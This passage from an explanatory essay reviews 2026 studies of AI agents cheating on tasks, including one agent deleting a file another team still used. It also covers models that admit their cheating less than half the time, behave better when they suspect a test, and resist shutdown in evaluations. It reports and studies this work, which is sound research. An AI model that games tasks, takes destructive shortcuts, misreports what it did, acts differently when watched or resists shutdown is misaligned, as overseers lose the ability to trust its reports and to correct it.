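Cheating doesn't rise with ability here, since some of the most capable models cheat least. Ability alone doesn't seem to prevent it either. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated less often than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model. The two OpenAI models have similar rates, as do the two from Anthropic, which suggests that each company's training matters a good deal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies differ in many ways and Google's models differ widely from one another.

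Even a reliable measure of how often a model cheats would reveal little about its goals. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been pursuing a high score regardless of the harm, or it may just have failed to check whether anyone needed the file. A model can also have a low cheating rate because it didn't find the shortcut.

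Cheating rates also depend heavily on instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Warnings against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after a warning. A hungry person may eat less when a notice forbids eating, but her hunger doesn't fall by three quarters. Cheating rates likewise measure behaviour, and researchers have to infer any drive behind it.

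In an earlier set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five of the models it tested sometimes cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, or about 37 and 67 of each model's 475 completed runs. When the testers asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. All the cheating helped a model reach the goal the testers had set, so it doesn't require any other goal.

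### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

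In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. Still, they raise the possibility that Fable's low rate in Gray Swan's tests partly reflects its ability to recognise a test.

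Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well. Zhang and colleagues saved the reasoning of three models, and two of them called almost every scenario a test but still showed self-preservation. Telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent. A model might even resist shutdown more readily if it believes nothing real is at stake.

It can also be hard to tell what a model believes about its situation. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, some models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. A model could recognise a safety test and still be wrong about which behaviour would be rewarded.

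Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following a model through training instead of only testing it afterward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. This method could help show whether self-preservation grows because training rewards it directly or because it accompanies something else that training rewards, such as finishing a task.
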